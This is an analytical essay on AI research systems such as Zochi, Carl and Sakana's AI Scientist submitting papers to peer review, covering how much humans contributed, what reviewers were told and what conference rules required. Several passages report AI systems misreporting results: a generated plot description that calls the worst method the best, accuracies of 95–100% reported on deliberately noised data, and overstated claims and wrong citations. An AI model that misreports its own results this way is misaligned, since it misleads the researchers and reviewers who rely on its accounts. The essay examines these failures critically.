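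Grading by stage is a big improvement on a single label, but it is hard to say what counts as 95% of a hypothesis. The scale also leaves out several decisions that matter here. Based on Intology's account, Tempest would score close to 12 whether Zochi or a person had replied to the reviewers.

### Who did what

The table below divides the work more finely. The entries for CS-ReFT come from Zhou's acknowledgements, and those for Tempest come from Intology's announcement. The entries for Carl come from AI News (2025) for the first papers and Buntz for the full-length one, and both relay Autoscience's account. Nobody outside the companies has confirmed the entries.

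| Stage | CS-ReFT | Tempest | Carl's first papers | Carl's full-length paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the field | Not stated | People | Not stated | Not stated |
| Choosing the idea | Zochi | Zochi | Carl | Carl, building on an idea from the first papers |
| Coding | Zochi | Zochi | Carl | Carl, by implication |
| Running experiments | Zochi | Zochi | Carl | Carl, by implication |
| Copying text between models | Not stated | Not stated | People, occasionally | Not stated |
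| Deciding whether to continue | Not stated | No human involvement, according to Intology | People, with "continue" or "stop" signals | Not stated |
| Writing | Zochi, with final edits by people | Zochi, with minor fixes by people | Carl, with human help on the debut paper's related work and language | Carl |
| Figures | People made the diagram | People | Carl | Carl, by implication |
| Citations | Not stated | People usually format them | People checked and formatted them | People made minor edits |
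| Checking | People checked results and code | People checked results and code in several rounds | People reviewed the code and reran the experiments | Not stated |
| Choosing what to submit | Not stated | People | Not stated | Not stated |
| Answering reviewers | Not stated | People | Not stated | Not stated |

The last row may have so many gaps because workshops often skip the exchange between authors and reviewers. Sakana AI indicates that the workshop it submitted to had none. The gaps in the row above are harder to excuse, because somebody chose to submit these papers and the companies explain how only for Tempest.

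Sources disagree about how much people contributed to the related-work section of Carl's debut paper. AI News reports that Autoscience's team "helped craft" it and that later submissions didn't need this help. Sakana AI, which was competing with Autoscience to be first, cites Autoscience's technical report as admitting that people needed to write the section, and says this of Carl's early papers generally. Sakana puts "related works section" in quotation marks but not "write", so the stronger verb may be its own. The difference matters somewhat because this section has to show that an idea is new, which takes more judgement than formatting. Undark says only that the four papers had "varying levels of human input".

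It is also unclear whether people intervened while Zochi was running. *FlowSearch* (2025), a paper about another AI research system, says people stepped in before major computation and during the final polishing. The earlier step would be a checkpoint much like Carl's. *An "AI researcher" has written a paper on optimizing AI architecture*, the LessWrong post about CS-ReFT, also mentions human feedback during the work, without giving a source. Intology says the later version of Zochi runs without people until the manuscript stage. All three accounts could be right if the earlier version had a checkpoint that was removed from the later one. In that case, the CS-ReFT cell should read "people" and the Tempest cell is correct.

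Autoscience checked more than Carl's "citations and formatting". According to AI News, staff reviewed every line of code, reran the experiments and checked whether earlier work had already presented the ideas. Researchers from MIT, Stanford and Berkeley also verified the research at a hackathon. These checks make it less likely that Carl invented its results, but they could also have required staff to make decisions about the research. If a rerun had failed, staff would have had to drop the paper, fix the code or send Carl back to work. The published accounts don't mention whether this ever happened.

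The parameter error in CS-ReFT is weak evidence that Intology's people did not change the science. A researcher who had reworked the paper would probably have noticed that the router alone had more parameters than the total reported for the method. The diagram, which a person made, shows the router choosing edits based on the input, but the router described in the text can't do that. The person who drew it seems to have accepted Zochi's description without checking it.

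### Did Zochi pass peer review independently?

For Intology's claim to hold in its ordinary sense, three things would have to be true:

1. People gave Zochi a field, and nothing else that shaped the research.
2. Zochi did the research and wrote the paper.
3. Nothing that people did afterwards helped the paper get in.

Intology has a good case on the second point, because its account of what Zochi did is specific and nothing in the public record contradicts it.

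The starting point for the ACL paper is less clear. It built on Siege, the workshop version, rather than starting from the very short brief "novel jailbreaking methods". Siege was already about attacks over several turns and used a tree search. Zochi must have made those choices months earlier, in the version that Intology describes as much less advanced. By the time of the ACL submission, Siege was a finished paper that workshop reviewers had accepted. Somebody presumably decided to give this project, rather than another, a second round. Intology credits Zochi with the improved design and the additional experiments but doesn't explain what input Zochi received for that round, or whether it included the workshop reviewers' comments.

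The third point fails, mainly because of the rebuttal. Intology says its staff handled communication with the reviewers and wrote the rebuttal by hand, without Zochi. The meta-review comes after the rebuttal, so people had already argued for Tempest when it got its score of 4. A rebuttal can clear up a misunderstanding, concede a weakness or report a new result that a reviewer asked for. Writing a good one requires understanding the method well enough to defend it against criticism.

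The rebuttal may have made no difference, since the reviewers may have liked the paper from the start. The initial scores would help settle this, but Intology reports only the final meta-review score. It also doesn't say whether the reviewers asked for extra experiments or, if they did, who ran them.

The checks before submission also count against the word "independently", though less, because the paper would have been the same without them if they found nothing. But Intology's staff satisfied themselves that the results were real before reviewers saw the paper, and there is no evidence that Zochi could have reliably made that judgement alone.

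Intology also chose which paper to submit. It says it submitted only one because it judged this contribution valuable enough for peer review and didn't want to burden reviewers. This means people had already judged the paper before the reviewers did.

Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready* sensibly reports the acceptance as Intology's claim, and adds in brackets that people verified results and communicated with the reviewers. It would be more accurate for Intology to say that Zochi did nearly all the research and writing, and that Intology's staff then took the paper through peer review. If Intology's account is right, that is still an impressive result for May 2025.

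Intology would reply that Zochi supplied the intellectual content, and that figures, formatting and correspondence don't make a paper a scientific contribution. This argument has some merit. A doctoral student's supervisor often suggests the field, checks the results, decides when a paper is ready and helps with the rebuttal, and the student still gets credit for the idea. Intology invites this comparison by calling Zochi "the first PhD-level agent".

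The word "independently" is still inaccurate, because humans wrote the whole rebuttal. Few people would say that a student had passed review independently if the supervisor had done that. Intology also says that its human authors remain responsible for validating methods and interpreting results, and interpreting results is intellectual work. Being responsible for this work doesn't mean they did it, and Intology doesn't say in the announcement how much of it they did.

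Intology also argues that contributions "should be judged by their substance rather than their source". This is a reasonable argument for letting reviewers accept AI-written papers, but it doesn't help establish who or what did the work, and Intology's claim to be first depends entirely on that.

### Why go and stop signals matter

Autoscience says its "continue" and "stop" signals save computing time and don't influence the specifics of the research. This is probably true for any single project, because a person who types "continue" hasn't supplied a hypothesis or changed a number.

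The staff's go or stop signals influence which projects become papers. How much this matters depends on why they stopped Carl. A short script could replace staff who stopped it whenever its code had crashed five times in a row. Stopping it because an idea seemed dull or had already been published would take what researchers call taste, which takes years to develop. Go or stop decisions are a small part of long-term planning, which Cowan told Buntz people do better than language models. Cowan added that combining the two looked like the first step towards progress.

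It also matters when staff stop a project. Stopping it before any results come in selects for promising ideas, while stopping it later because the results look weak selects for good results, some of which will be due to luck. The finished papers would then look stronger than the system's usual work, even if nobody had edited them. Neither Autoscience nor AI News specifies at which stages staff gave the signals, or what they had seen by then.

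Choosing which paper to submit works the same way at the end of the process. The more drafts people choose from, the less readers can infer about a typical draft from one acceptance. Cowan said that Autoscience sometimes produces more papers than its staff can read, which suggests that there may have been many to choose from. That remark was about internal studies, though, and not necessarily the batch of four.

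Sakana's researchers have published the best argument for the other side, which is that human selection saves money but adds nothing to the science. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that they manually selected the most promising outputs at each stage. They point out that without this selection, the system would still have produced the same papers in the same form, along with others and at a higher total cost.

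The papers would have existed without human selection, but a good paper among bad ones is of limited use until someone finds it, and finding it is part of research. Yamada and colleagues report that people chose the three papers. To show that this was unnecessary, they needed to let the system choose. They had built an automated reviewer whose accept-or-reject decisions, by their measurements, matched those of real conferences about as well as human reviewers match each other. If it had ranked the same three papers at the top, their argument would be much stronger.

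Autoscience could run a similar test by letting every stopped project continue and comparing the results with those of the approved projects. If the stopped projects turned out equally good, then the signals were a way to save money, as Autoscience says.

### The records that would settle it

Most of these questions have factual answers that the companies could give. Checking their accounts would take:

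- every instruction that people gave the system, with dates, including text they pasted in from other models
- a list of all the projects the system started, with the reasons for stopping the ones that stopped
- the discarded drafts, and the system's last draft of each submitted paper before anybody edited it
- the history of the code, with human changes marked
- the initial reviews, the rebuttal and any changes made in response

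Neither Intology nor Autoscience appears to have released a log of a full run, a rejected draft or an unedited version of an accepted paper. The catalogue entry *Zochi (Intology)* mentions no run logs or discarded drafts. Autoscience has published a technical report and, according to Sakana AI, the reviews of two of Carl's first papers.

If an outsider runs the released Tempest code and gets the same success rates, the result is real, but that doesn't show who wrote the code. Cowan told Undark that the standards built into Carl include making its work reproducible and preventing plagiarism and false attribution. Those are good standards, but meeting them wouldn't show how much of the work people did.

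Nihar Shah has proposed that journals and conferences audit the logs of the research process along with the code. Shah's main concern is poor methodology, such as choosing a favourable dataset or reporting only positive results, but the logs would also show where people stepped in. Agents4Science already does part of this by having an AI agent audit each paper's code and publishing the report with the paper's listing.

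A log from Sakana shows how such records can reveal a system's mistakes. Yamada and colleagues printed records from a run of August 2025, several months after their workshop experiment, in which the system tested ways of making image classifiers rely less on misleading cues. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the record gives each method's accuracy on the group of images it handled worst. Ordinary training scored 80.9%, and three variants of the new method scored 81.5%, 79.8% and 71.1%. But the same record includes an automatically generated description of the plots, in which the 71.1% variant is "performing slightly better than other methods". Anyone with the log can easily see the contradiction. A reviewer could not have caught the error if the description had gone into a paper without the numbers. If a person had corrected it without saying so, outsiders would not have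 known that the system had made a mistake.

### How Sakana described its own part

Sakana AI claimed more autonomy for its 2025 experiment than Intology or Autoscience claimed for their systems, and it also disclosed more about what its people did. The company says it gave the system a broad topic, picked three papers and changed nothing in them. The contribution statements add that Yamada, Lange and Shengran Hu each went through many of the generated papers to decide which to submit, and also checked the code. *The AI Scientist-v2* included the same statement in April 2025, so readers could learn about the selection within weeks of the announcement.

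The company has described the selection in two slightly different ways. The 2025 announcement says the team submitted what it thought were the top three papers, considering quality and diversity. Yamada and colleagues (2026) list three criteria: whether the idea suited the workshop, whether the code implemented it correctly and ran without errors, and whether the formatting was right. Most of these are technical checks, while picking the best papers requires the kind of expert judgement reviewers make. The team may well have done both, first discarding papers that failed the checks and then choosing among the rest.

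People also influenced the experiments somewhat. Sakana AI says it encouraged the system to repeat each experiment intended for a paper several times. One of the three submissions used a dataset on crop pests and diseases that apparently wasn't in the online library the system could download from by itself, so a person probably downloaded it and added instructions for its use. These interventions were small, and Sakana's papers can most fairly be called end-to-end because people didn't write or format any part of them, but they weren't strictly autonomous. Intology's staff edited the paper and answered reviewers. Sakana's staff did neither, but they read through many papers to find three worth submitting, and it isn't obvious which company's staff contributed more.

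A year later, Sakana described an accepted paper very differently. In *The Agentic Scientist*, Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026) present a newer system and report that ALIFE 2026, an artificial life conference, accepted a paper made with a development version of it for a talk in the main programme. They stress that human researchers produced the paper "using The Agentic Scientist as a tool" and remain responsible for its methods and claims.

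People did more of the work on this project than Intology reports for Tempest. They chose the topic, which was how to extend error diffusion, an old way of training neural networks without backpropagation (the standard method for working out how each weight should change). They also set the objective, selected the benchmarks and wrote rules for what counted as a valid solution, including a ban on reintroducing backpropagation. Within those rules, the system proposed variants, wrote and ran the code, investigated failures and made plots. When the work moved from image classification to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, people transferred the best version and set up the new test environments.

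Lange and colleagues also counted their edits. Between the system's manuscript and the submission, they inserted the equivalent of 664 words and deleted 405, or 17.5% and 10.7% of the manuscript's length. After the reviews, they inserted another 1,329 and deleted 630, or 32.8% and 15.6% of the submitted version's length. They still call the human edits "limited" in their list of contributions. Intology calls its own edits "minor" and gives no numbers.

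Word counts can also understate an edit, because changing a few words can change what a paper claims. The system had written that its method "significantly exceeds" a standard one, and the researchers changed this to "performs on par with". They also added statistical analyses, removed several citations that didn't support the claims attached to them, and added a missing reference to the original work on error diffusion. A company could describe most of this as fixing the language and the citations, and Intology and Autoscience describe some of their own edits in similar terms. Their edits may have been trivial, but readers would need the drafts to check.

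The newer system is described more modestly, though it is presumably more capable than the one behind the 2025 experiment. Lange and colleagues write that fully autonomous research agents still have a limited "ideation radius", meaning they don't stray far from their starting point, and that they tend to chase small improvements in a score. This is close to what Cowan said about planning in 2025. Although Lange and colleagues describe their own project carefully, in the same paper they loosely call Intology's and Autoscience's systems, along with their own earlier one, "end-to-end autonomous systems".

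## Whether organisers and reviewers were told

Sakana AI asked ICLR's organisers before submitting machine-written papers. An ICLR spokesperson confirmed to Kyle Wiggers of TechCrunch that Intology and Autoscience did not (*Academics accuse AI startups of co-opting peer review for publicity*, 2025). It is unclear whether anyone at ACL knew about Zochi before accepting Tempest. Intology discusses authorship, checking and the rebuttal in its announcement, but not what it told the conference.

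All three companies publicised their results, which is easy to mistake for having been open with the people who did the reviewing. A company can disclose an AI-written paper in four ways, and doing one doesn't imply the others:

- telling the organisers before submission, so that they can refuse
- getting reviewers' consent to assess AI-written papers
- telling readers in the paper itself
- announcing it publicly after the decision

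Intology told readers and made announcements. Both came too late for a reviewer who would rather have spent the time on something else.

### Why reviewers don't see the acknowledgements

Zochi's two workshop papers and the ACL paper contain an identical acknowledgement, which credits the hypothesis, ideas, experiments and writing to "Zochi, an AI artificial scientist system". It appears between the main text and the references in all three, including Zhou's CS-ReFT preprint.

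Reviewers normally don't see the acknowledgements. Authors remove them, along with their names, for double-blind review because thanking a funder or colleague often reveals who wrote the paper. Here, a search for "Zochi" would have led to Intology. The acknowledgement is a clear disclosure to readers, but it isn't evidence that reviewers knew.

Tempest has a second disclosure, in a footnote to the abstract, that the ACL reviewers could have seen. In it, Zhou and Arel take responsibility for the work but say that "the main intellectual contribution was conducted by an AI system". The footnote doesn't name a person, a company or a system, so Intology could have kept it in the anonymous version without revealing who the authors were. If it did, the reviewers knew from the first page that they were assessing an AI-written paper. Checking this would require the anonymous file that Intology submitted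 to ARR, because the public preprint is the version with names.

A reviewer of Tempest could also have learned about Zochi by coming across the Siege preprint, which had been public since March 2025. It has the same acknowledgement as Tempest and almost the same title. But conferences generally discourage reviewers from trying to identify authors, so Intology could not have relied on this to inform them.

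### The record for each paper

| Paper | Organisers told before submission | Reviewers' consent | Readers told in the paper | Public announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carl's first papers | No, according to ICLR | No | Withdrawn before the conference | By 3 March 2025 |
| Carl's full-length paper | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | By 26 April 2025 |
| CS-ReFT | No, according to ICLR | No | Yes, in the acknowledgements | March 2025 |
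| Siege | No, according to ICLR | No | Yes, in the acknowledgements | March 2025 |
| Tempest (ACL) | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, in a footnote and the acknowledgements | May 2025 |
| Sakana's three papers | Yes | Reviewers knew that some submissions were AI-written | Withdrawn, then posted by Sakana as AI-generated | March 2025 |

The entries for the early workshop papers are based mainly on the ICLR spokesperson's statement. Undark separately reports that Carl's reviewers did not know they were reading an AI system's work. One of the companies might have told a workshop's organisers without ICLR's leadership knowing, but neither AI News nor Intology mentions any such contact before submission.

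It is less clear whether Autoscience told the workshop that Carl had written the full-length paper. Wiggers's article appeared in March, and the spokesperson may not have been referring to this paper. Buntz reported the acceptance in late April without mentioning what Autoscience had told the workshop. Unlike Carl's first papers, this one stayed in the programme. The workshop may have known that an AI wrote it and not minded, or Autoscience may have changed its mind about withdrawing.

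Intology's staff wrote the ACL rebuttal themselves, so they could have told the reviewers in it. Intology's announcement doesn't mention whether they did. The company promised there to follow "responsible disclosure protocols", but this is a computer security term for warning the makers of a vulnerable product before publishing the flaw. It refers to warning the companies whose chatbots Tempest can jailbreak, not to informing ACL.

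ACL's organisers could have learned about Zochi from the public announcement in May, and the paper still appeared in the proceedings. That doesn't show that they had agreed to it in advance. They might have known all along, decided afterwards that the paper deserved its place, or had no rule under which to remove it.

### Sakana's experiment at ICLR

Sakana AI and its university collaborators got permission to submit their papers as an experiment on peer review. They chose an ICLR workshop called I Can't Believe It's Not Better (ICBINB), which collects negative results and unexpected failures in deep learning. Yamada and colleagues report that ICLR's leadership and the workshop's organisers both agreed, and that the team submitted to no other venue.

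They also had approval from the University of British Columbia's institutional review board. These boards check that research treats the people involved acceptably, and here those people were the reviewers. The approval meant that someone outside the project had considered the reviewers' interests. Intology's announcement doesn't mention such a board, but that doesn't suggest the company broke a rule, because a startup that pays for its own research usually has no legal duty to ask one.

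The team and the organisers agreed on three submissions to avoid overburdening the reviewers. Sakana AI says the reviewers were told that three of the workshop's 43 papers were likely to be AI-generated, but not which three. Everyone also agreed beforehand that the team would withdraw all three papers regardless of the reviews. Yamada and colleagues say they didn't want to set a precedent for publishing fully automated research before the field had standards for disclosing and evaluating it. After the reviews, the organisers were to reject the papers automatically and keep them off the public pages of OpenReview, ICLR's submission website.

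One of the three papers, *Compositional Regularization: Unexpected Obstacles in Enhancing Neural Network Generalization*, described a failed attempt to make neural networks better at handling new combinations of familiar parts by changing how they are trained. Reporting a failure suited the workshop. Three reviewers gave the paper 6, 7 and 6, where 6 means a weak accept and 7 an accept. Its average of 6.33 put it in the top 45% of submissions, and the workshop accepted about 70%. The other two papers scored below the acceptance threshold.

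"Accepted" slightly overstates the successful paper's status. The organisers skipped the meta-review because they knew the paper would be withdrawn, and Sakana acknowledges that the organisers could in theory have rejected it at that stage. The organisers later told the team that they would in all likelihood have accepted it.

The team also reviewed the three papers itself, as if for ICLR's main conference, and concluded that none was good enough. It published its comments alongside the papers. One problem was a citation error that Sakana calls embarrassing. The system credited the LSTM, a type of neural network that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, to a 2016 work by Goodfellow.

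ICBINB's audience could still learn about the experiment, because the workshop's programme includes Yamada and colleagues' report on the system and the papers it wrote, though not the papers themselves.

Sakana's procedure was much more considerate than the alternatives, though "consent" may be a little strong for what the reviewers gave. Wiggers writes that Sakana obtained their consent, while the company and Yamada and colleagues write that reviewers were informed. Reviewers who read the notice and carried on had agreed in a loose sense, but it is less clear how easily they could have declined to assess these papers while still reviewing for the workshop.

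### What happened after the acceptances

When Autoscience withdrew Carl's first papers, it said that "proper attribution is necessary for transparent science" and that people should be able to tell purely AI-generated work from human work, which Carl's reviewers had not been able to do. The company planned to propose a workshop at NeurIPS 2025 that would openly take papers from autonomous research systems, so anyone who chose to review there would know the papers could be AI-generated.

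Autoscience and Sakana both withdrew papers, but ICBINB's organisers had agreed to Sakana's whole plan, including the withdrawal. Autoscience withdrew Carl's papers after the organisers had recruited reviewers, collected reviews and made decisions. This kept undisclosed AI work out of the programme, but the organisers and reviewers had already spent time on it.

Intology seems not to have withdrawn its papers. According to *AI-authored papers*, a forum post from the time, the company was talking to workshop organisers about whether and how to present the results. The post puts this in quotation marks, but it is partly in the third person, so it is probably a paraphrase. The post doesn't give a start date for these talks, but if the ICLR spokesperson was right, they began after submission.

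ICLR's website now lists the jailbreaking paper under Andy Zhou and Ron Arel, with no mention of Zochi in the title, author line or abstract. The Siege preprint had named only Zhou. The listing follows Intology's policy of naming people as authors and AI systems in the acknowledgements, which is reasonable because a program can't be held responsible for errors. But conference listings usually leave out acknowledgements, so someone browsing the programme would take this for an ordinary paper by two people.

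### The objections and the companies' replies

Wiggers quotes several researchers who objected on social media within days of the announcements. Prithviraj Ammanabrolu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, complained that companies were using peer review as a human evaluation of their systems and that nobody had consented to do this work for free. Ashwinee Panda, a postdoctoral fellow at the University of Maryland who was organising an ICLR workshop, thought it disrespectful of reviewers' time to submit AI-generated papers without giving organisers the chance to refuse. Alexander Doria, a co-founder of the AI startup Pleias, wanted a regulated company or public agency to run such evaluations and pay the researchers who did them.

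Panda's objection is especially strong because Sakana had asked Panda's workshop to take part in its experiment and the workshop had declined. Organisers could therefore refuse when asked, and Intology and Autoscience avoided that risk by not asking.

The complaint about free product testing fits what the companies said. Cowan told Buntz that peer review built credibility for Autoscience's systems, but that he had not yet seen a fully automated reviewing system he trusted, so human reviewers were giving the company something it couldn't get from software. Intology's publicity quoted favourable remarks from its workshop reviews, including one reviewer's description of an idea as clever, which the reviewer presumably meant as feedback for a fellow researcher.

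A commercial motive alone doesn't make a submission improper. Companies have long published at these conferences to attract staff and customers, and students submit papers partly to get jobs. Reviewers accept this because authors mostly review other people's papers in return, and because a careful review helps a colleague do better next time. Zochi can't review for ACL in any recognised way, but its makers can, and they could also use the comments to improve it. Critics could still fairly object that reviewers had volunteered for the usual arrangement and weren't asked whether they accepted a different one.

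#### "We submitted only one paper"

Intology's restraint at ACL is a reasonable response to the complaint about reviewers' time, given how few papers were involved. Sakana submitted three papers, Autoscience at least five, and Intology three or four, counting workshops. If each had three reviewers, they required roughly three dozen reviews, a negligible number compared with the total for ICLR and ACL.

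The reply is weaker as a general defence. Workshop reviewers had already spent time assessing the work as Siege before conference reviewers assessed it as Tempest. Sakana and Intology both limited their submissions to protect reviewers, but Sakana agreed the number with the organisers, while Intology decided alone what burden was fair.

Restraint by each company also won't keep the number of AI-written papers down for long. Scientific American reports that Sakana's system took about 15 hours to produce a passable paper, which Clune estimated cost around $140. If three reviewers each spend three hours on such a paper, that is nine hours of expert time, which would cost far more than $140 if it were paid. Yanan Sui of Tsinghua University, the senior workshop chair for ICLR 2026, told the magazine that AI-written papers were "probably going to make things much worse". Aaron Schein, one of the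 ICBINB organisers who had agreed to Sakana's experiment, said he didn't think anything could be done about the technology improving.

#### "Judge the work by its substance"

Like Intology, Autoscience argues that the origin of a result shouldn't decide whether it counts. This seems right about publication. If Tempest's attack works, people who build chatbots should know about it, no matter who thought of it.

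It doesn't answer Panda or Ammanabrolu, who objected to the lack of permission. Someone can believe that good AI-written papers deserve publication and also that volunteer reviewers should know when they are part of a test.

Reviewers have little time for checks and have to guess where they are most needed. Knowing that an AI system produced a paper can also help them judge its substance, because AI systems make some mistakes that human authors rarely do. Undark describes a test in which Shah's team added noise to a dataset to make near-perfect accuracy impossible, but Sakana's AI Scientist-v2 still reported 95% and sometimes 100%. A reviewer who knew that such a system had run the experiments would have good reason to ask for the code and check where the data came from. The same knowledge might have prompted a reviewer of CS-ReFT to do the short multiplication that shows its parameter count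 is wrong.

#### "People take responsibility"

Intology's remaining reply is that its human authors are responsible for the work. This helps readers, who can contact somebody when they find a mistake. Listing Zochi as the author would be worse, because nobody would be accountable.

This supports a better defence than the one Intology gives. Researchers routinely use software without asking a conference's permission. If Zhou and Arel take responsibility for Tempest as they would for any other paper, then Zochi was their tool and the submission was an ordinary one. On this view, they owed the organisers only what the rules required at the time. ICLR has since added an explicit requirement for its 2026 conference that authors and reviewers disclose any use of language models.

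Intology's headline claim is that Zochi independently passed peer review, which treats the review of Tempest as a test of Zochi. If it was a test, Intology should have asked the reviewers, or at least ACL's chairs. If Tempest was an ordinary paper by two people using a powerful tool, there was less need to ask, but then the acceptance belongs to those two people. Intology wants credit for Zochi passing a test without the obligation to ask the people who ran it.

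This criticism depends on Intology not having told ACL. If Intology did tell ACL, the objection about consent would mostly not apply to Tempest, though it would still apply to the workshop papers.

### Would advance notice have biased the reviews?

Reviewers who know that a machine wrote a paper may mark it down out of irritation or up out of curiosity, and either would make the score a poor measure of quality. This is a respectable reason not to tell them. Sakana AI asks in its announcement whether people should judge AI-generated science on its merits first to avoid bias against it.

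But while this is a reason not to tell reviewers which paper is AI-written, it is hardly a reason not to tell the organisers. ACL's programme chairs could have known about Zochi without telling the reviewers. Workshops are slightly more difficult because the organisers often make the final decisions themselves, but one organiser could handle the request and stay out of the decision on that paper. Intology and Autoscience could have asked permission with almost no effect on the test.

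Sakana told the reviewers as well as the organisers, but did not say which papers were AI-written. With three such papers among 43, a reviewer with three randomly assigned papers would have had about a one-in-five chance of getting at least one, so most reviewers' suspicions would have been wrong. If the notice made everybody a bit harsher on every paper, the ranking would barely change. The AI-written papers would be at a disadvantage only if reviewers could recognise them, which is possible, since duplicated figures and invented references are fairly good clues.

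The results are somewhat reassuring, since the notice didn't stop one paper from scoring above the bar. Bias might have kept the other two below it, but Yamada and colleagues reported in 2026 that they too thought only one of the three met the workshop's standard, even though they had good reason to favour their own system's work. That evidence is weaker than it first looks, because Sakana wrote in 2025 that all three might qualify for a workshop.

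Scores from reviewers who had no notice offer a rough comparison. According to *AI-authored papers*, CS-ReFT received 7, 6 and 7, an average of 6.67, only a third of a point above Sakana's best paper. Carl's reviewers weren't told either, and Sakana says, citing Autoscience's technical report, that on average they recommended rejection but the Tiny Papers track accepted the papers anyway. Reviewers without notice were evidently not always generous. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of the notice, because these were different papers at different workshops. Sakana, as a competitor, also had an interest in pointing out Carl's low scores.

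A proper test would give the same AI-written papers to two randomly chosen groups of reviewers and tell only one group that some submissions came from AI systems. To get consent, a conference could ask all its reviewers at the start of the year whether they would accept occasional test papers, without saying when the papers would arrive or what kind they would be. By the time a paper arrived, this general warning would probably have little effect on how reviewers read it. ARR would suit this test because it runs regular review cycles.

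Asking permission introduces a different bias, because the organisers who agree aren't typical. Panda's workshop refused, while ICBINB, where Sakana got its score, accepted. A workshop that welcomes failed experiments and allows an experiment on its own reviewers may be unusually open to an odd submission. Medical trials have a similar problem, since volunteers differ from other patients. Researchers deal with it by recruiting more widely and describing who took part, not by enrolling people without asking.

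## Conference rules on papers written by AI

ACL's rules in early 2025 covered who could be an author and what authors had to disclose, but its ethics policy did not require them to ask permission before submitting an AI-written paper. Tempest met the disclosure rule, at least in its public version, but it is doubtful whether the two people named on it qualified as authors. Carl's papers went to ICLR workshops, where the rules seem to have been much less settled.

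### ACL's rules when Intology submitted Tempest

*ACL Policy on Publication Ethics* (Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka, 2024) sets out the rules in force at the time. An AI tool can't be an author, and authors must disclose in the acknowledgements any use of AI tools to create content. ACL's executive approved the rules on 15 June 2024, and the 2025 revisions didn't change the wording on AI authorship.

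The policy lists six uses of AI, from trivial to serious. Authors needn't disclose proofreading tools or predictive keyboards. If a model writes text about existing ideas, they must specify where and convince the reviewers that somebody checked it. If a model suggests an idea that would earn a human colleague credit, they must disclose that too, and ACL assumes that they then develop the idea themselves. The last category, "New ideas + new text", describes Tempest. ACL addresses it in only one sentence, stating that it doesn't consider a generative model able to meet the requirements of co-authorship.

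ACL's 2024 policy rules out Zochi as an author, but it doesn't settle whether ACL would accept the paper. The 2023 policy was clearer. It discouraged authors from letting a model supply both the ideas and the text, and invited those who did so anyway to make their case to the reviewers. The 2024 policy includes neither provision.

| Requirement in early 2025 | Tempest |
|---|---|
| No AI system as an author | Met |
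| Disclosure in the acknowledgements | Met in the public version |
| Declaration of AI use in ARR's checklist | Unclear |
| Disclosure of similar earlier work | Unclear |
| Every author meets all four authorship criteria | Doubtful |

Under those four criteria, an author must:

- contribute substantially to the conception or design of the work, or to gathering, analysing or interpreting the data
- draft the paper or revise it critically "for important intellectual content"
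- approve the final version
- agree to be accountable for the work

Zhou and Arel evidently approved Tempest and took responsibility for it. It is harder to show that they contributed enough to the research and the writing, because they credit Zochi with both in their acknowledgement. Intology says its human authors are responsible for interpreting results, which would count as a contribution. But final edits and a diagram don't obviously amount to critical revision. Writing the rebuttal required a real understanding of the work, though a rebuttal isn't part of the paper.

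The criteria work badly for a paper like this. The more Zochi did, the weaker Zhou and Arel's claim to authorship, and a paper that an AI system produced alone would have no eligible author. Cahill and colleagues probably didn't intend to ban such papers, though the criteria could be read that way. They seem to have been thinking mainly of human collaborators, since they warn against denying someone authorship by not letting them help with the draft. If ACL had applied the criteria strictly, Intology's best defence would have been that people did more of the work than it had told the public.

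ACL Rolling Review (ARR) also asks authors whether they used AI assistants in their research, coding or writing, and where they describe it. The question is in the *ARR Responsible NLP Research checklist*, part of the submission form, and ARR asks reviewers to consider the checklist answers. ARR says that since December 2024 a misleading checklist has been grounds for desk rejection (rejection without a full review). If Intology answered truthfully, Tempest's reviewers had at least some notice that AI was involved. But they would have learned little from a bare "yes", since someone who had used ChatGPT to tidy up code would give the same answer.

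The checklist also asks for the total computing budget, including experiments left out of the paper. For a system that runs many trials in parallel, that number would give outsiders a rough idea of how much work went into the published result. The checklist answers for Tempest don't seem to be public. ARR began attaching checklists to accepted papers later that year, starting with EMNLP, another language-processing conference, as it announced in ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025).

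Authors had to disclose similar papers, "whether published or submitted", and explain what was new, which for Tempest meant disclosing Siege, its workshop version. The timing was tighter than Intology's account suggests. ACL's submission deadline was 15 February 2025, a month before the Siege preprint appeared, so Intology probably submitted Tempest before it knew whether the workshops would accept Siege. The workshop reviewers' comments are therefore unlikely to have shaped the version submitted to ARR. Having both versions under review at once was probably allowed if the workshop didn't archive its papers, since ARR's current ban on parallel submissions covers only archival workshops.

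### ICLR and the workshop papers

ICLR first explicitly required disclosure of language-model use for its 2026 conference, too late to apply to Carl's papers or Zochi's workshop papers. It is unclear whether a general ICLR rule or the workshops' own rules already required something similar. Autoscience withdrew Carl's first papers while organisers worked out how to handle such work, which suggests that no settled rule existed. Not telling anyone that an AI had written the papers was inconsiderate, but it is hard to call it a breach of the rules.

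ACL's policy covers only ACL's own venues, so it didn't apply to any of these papers. CS-ReFT and Siege would have met its disclosure rule because their acknowledgements credit Zochi. It is unclear whether Carl's full-length paper itself names Carl, which the rule would have required.

### Disclosure now

ICLR now seems to require more than disclosure. Yanan Sui, the senior workshop chair for ICLR 2026, told Scientific American that the main conference has "strict rules" against purely AI-written papers. Authors who use AI have to state how they used it.

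The ban's scope depends largely on the meaning of "purely". People edited Zochi's workshop papers and checked or formatted Carl's citations, while Sakana's staff changed nothing in the papers they submitted. If any human editing is enough to exempt a paper, a similar rule at the 2025 workshops would have allowed Zochi's and Carl's papers and excluded Sakana's, even though Sakana was the only one of the three companies that asked ICLR's permission.

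Conferences have known from the start that such rules are hard to enforce. When ICML, another large machine learning conference, restricted text from language models in 2023, it still let authors use them to lightly edit their own writing. In *Clarification on Large Language Model Policy LLM* (2023), the conference's leaders acknowledged that it was difficult to detect whether a model had written a passage. They planned no automated checks that year and would investigate possible violations case by case.

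In *AI-generated conference submissions*, Balzer (2026) told a mailing list for programming-language researchers about reviewing several papers that seemed almost entirely written by AI. The papers had good sentences and plausible-looking proofs but made no sense as a whole. Balzer could tell quickly that something was wrong, but still had to work through the formal arguments to justify rejecting them.

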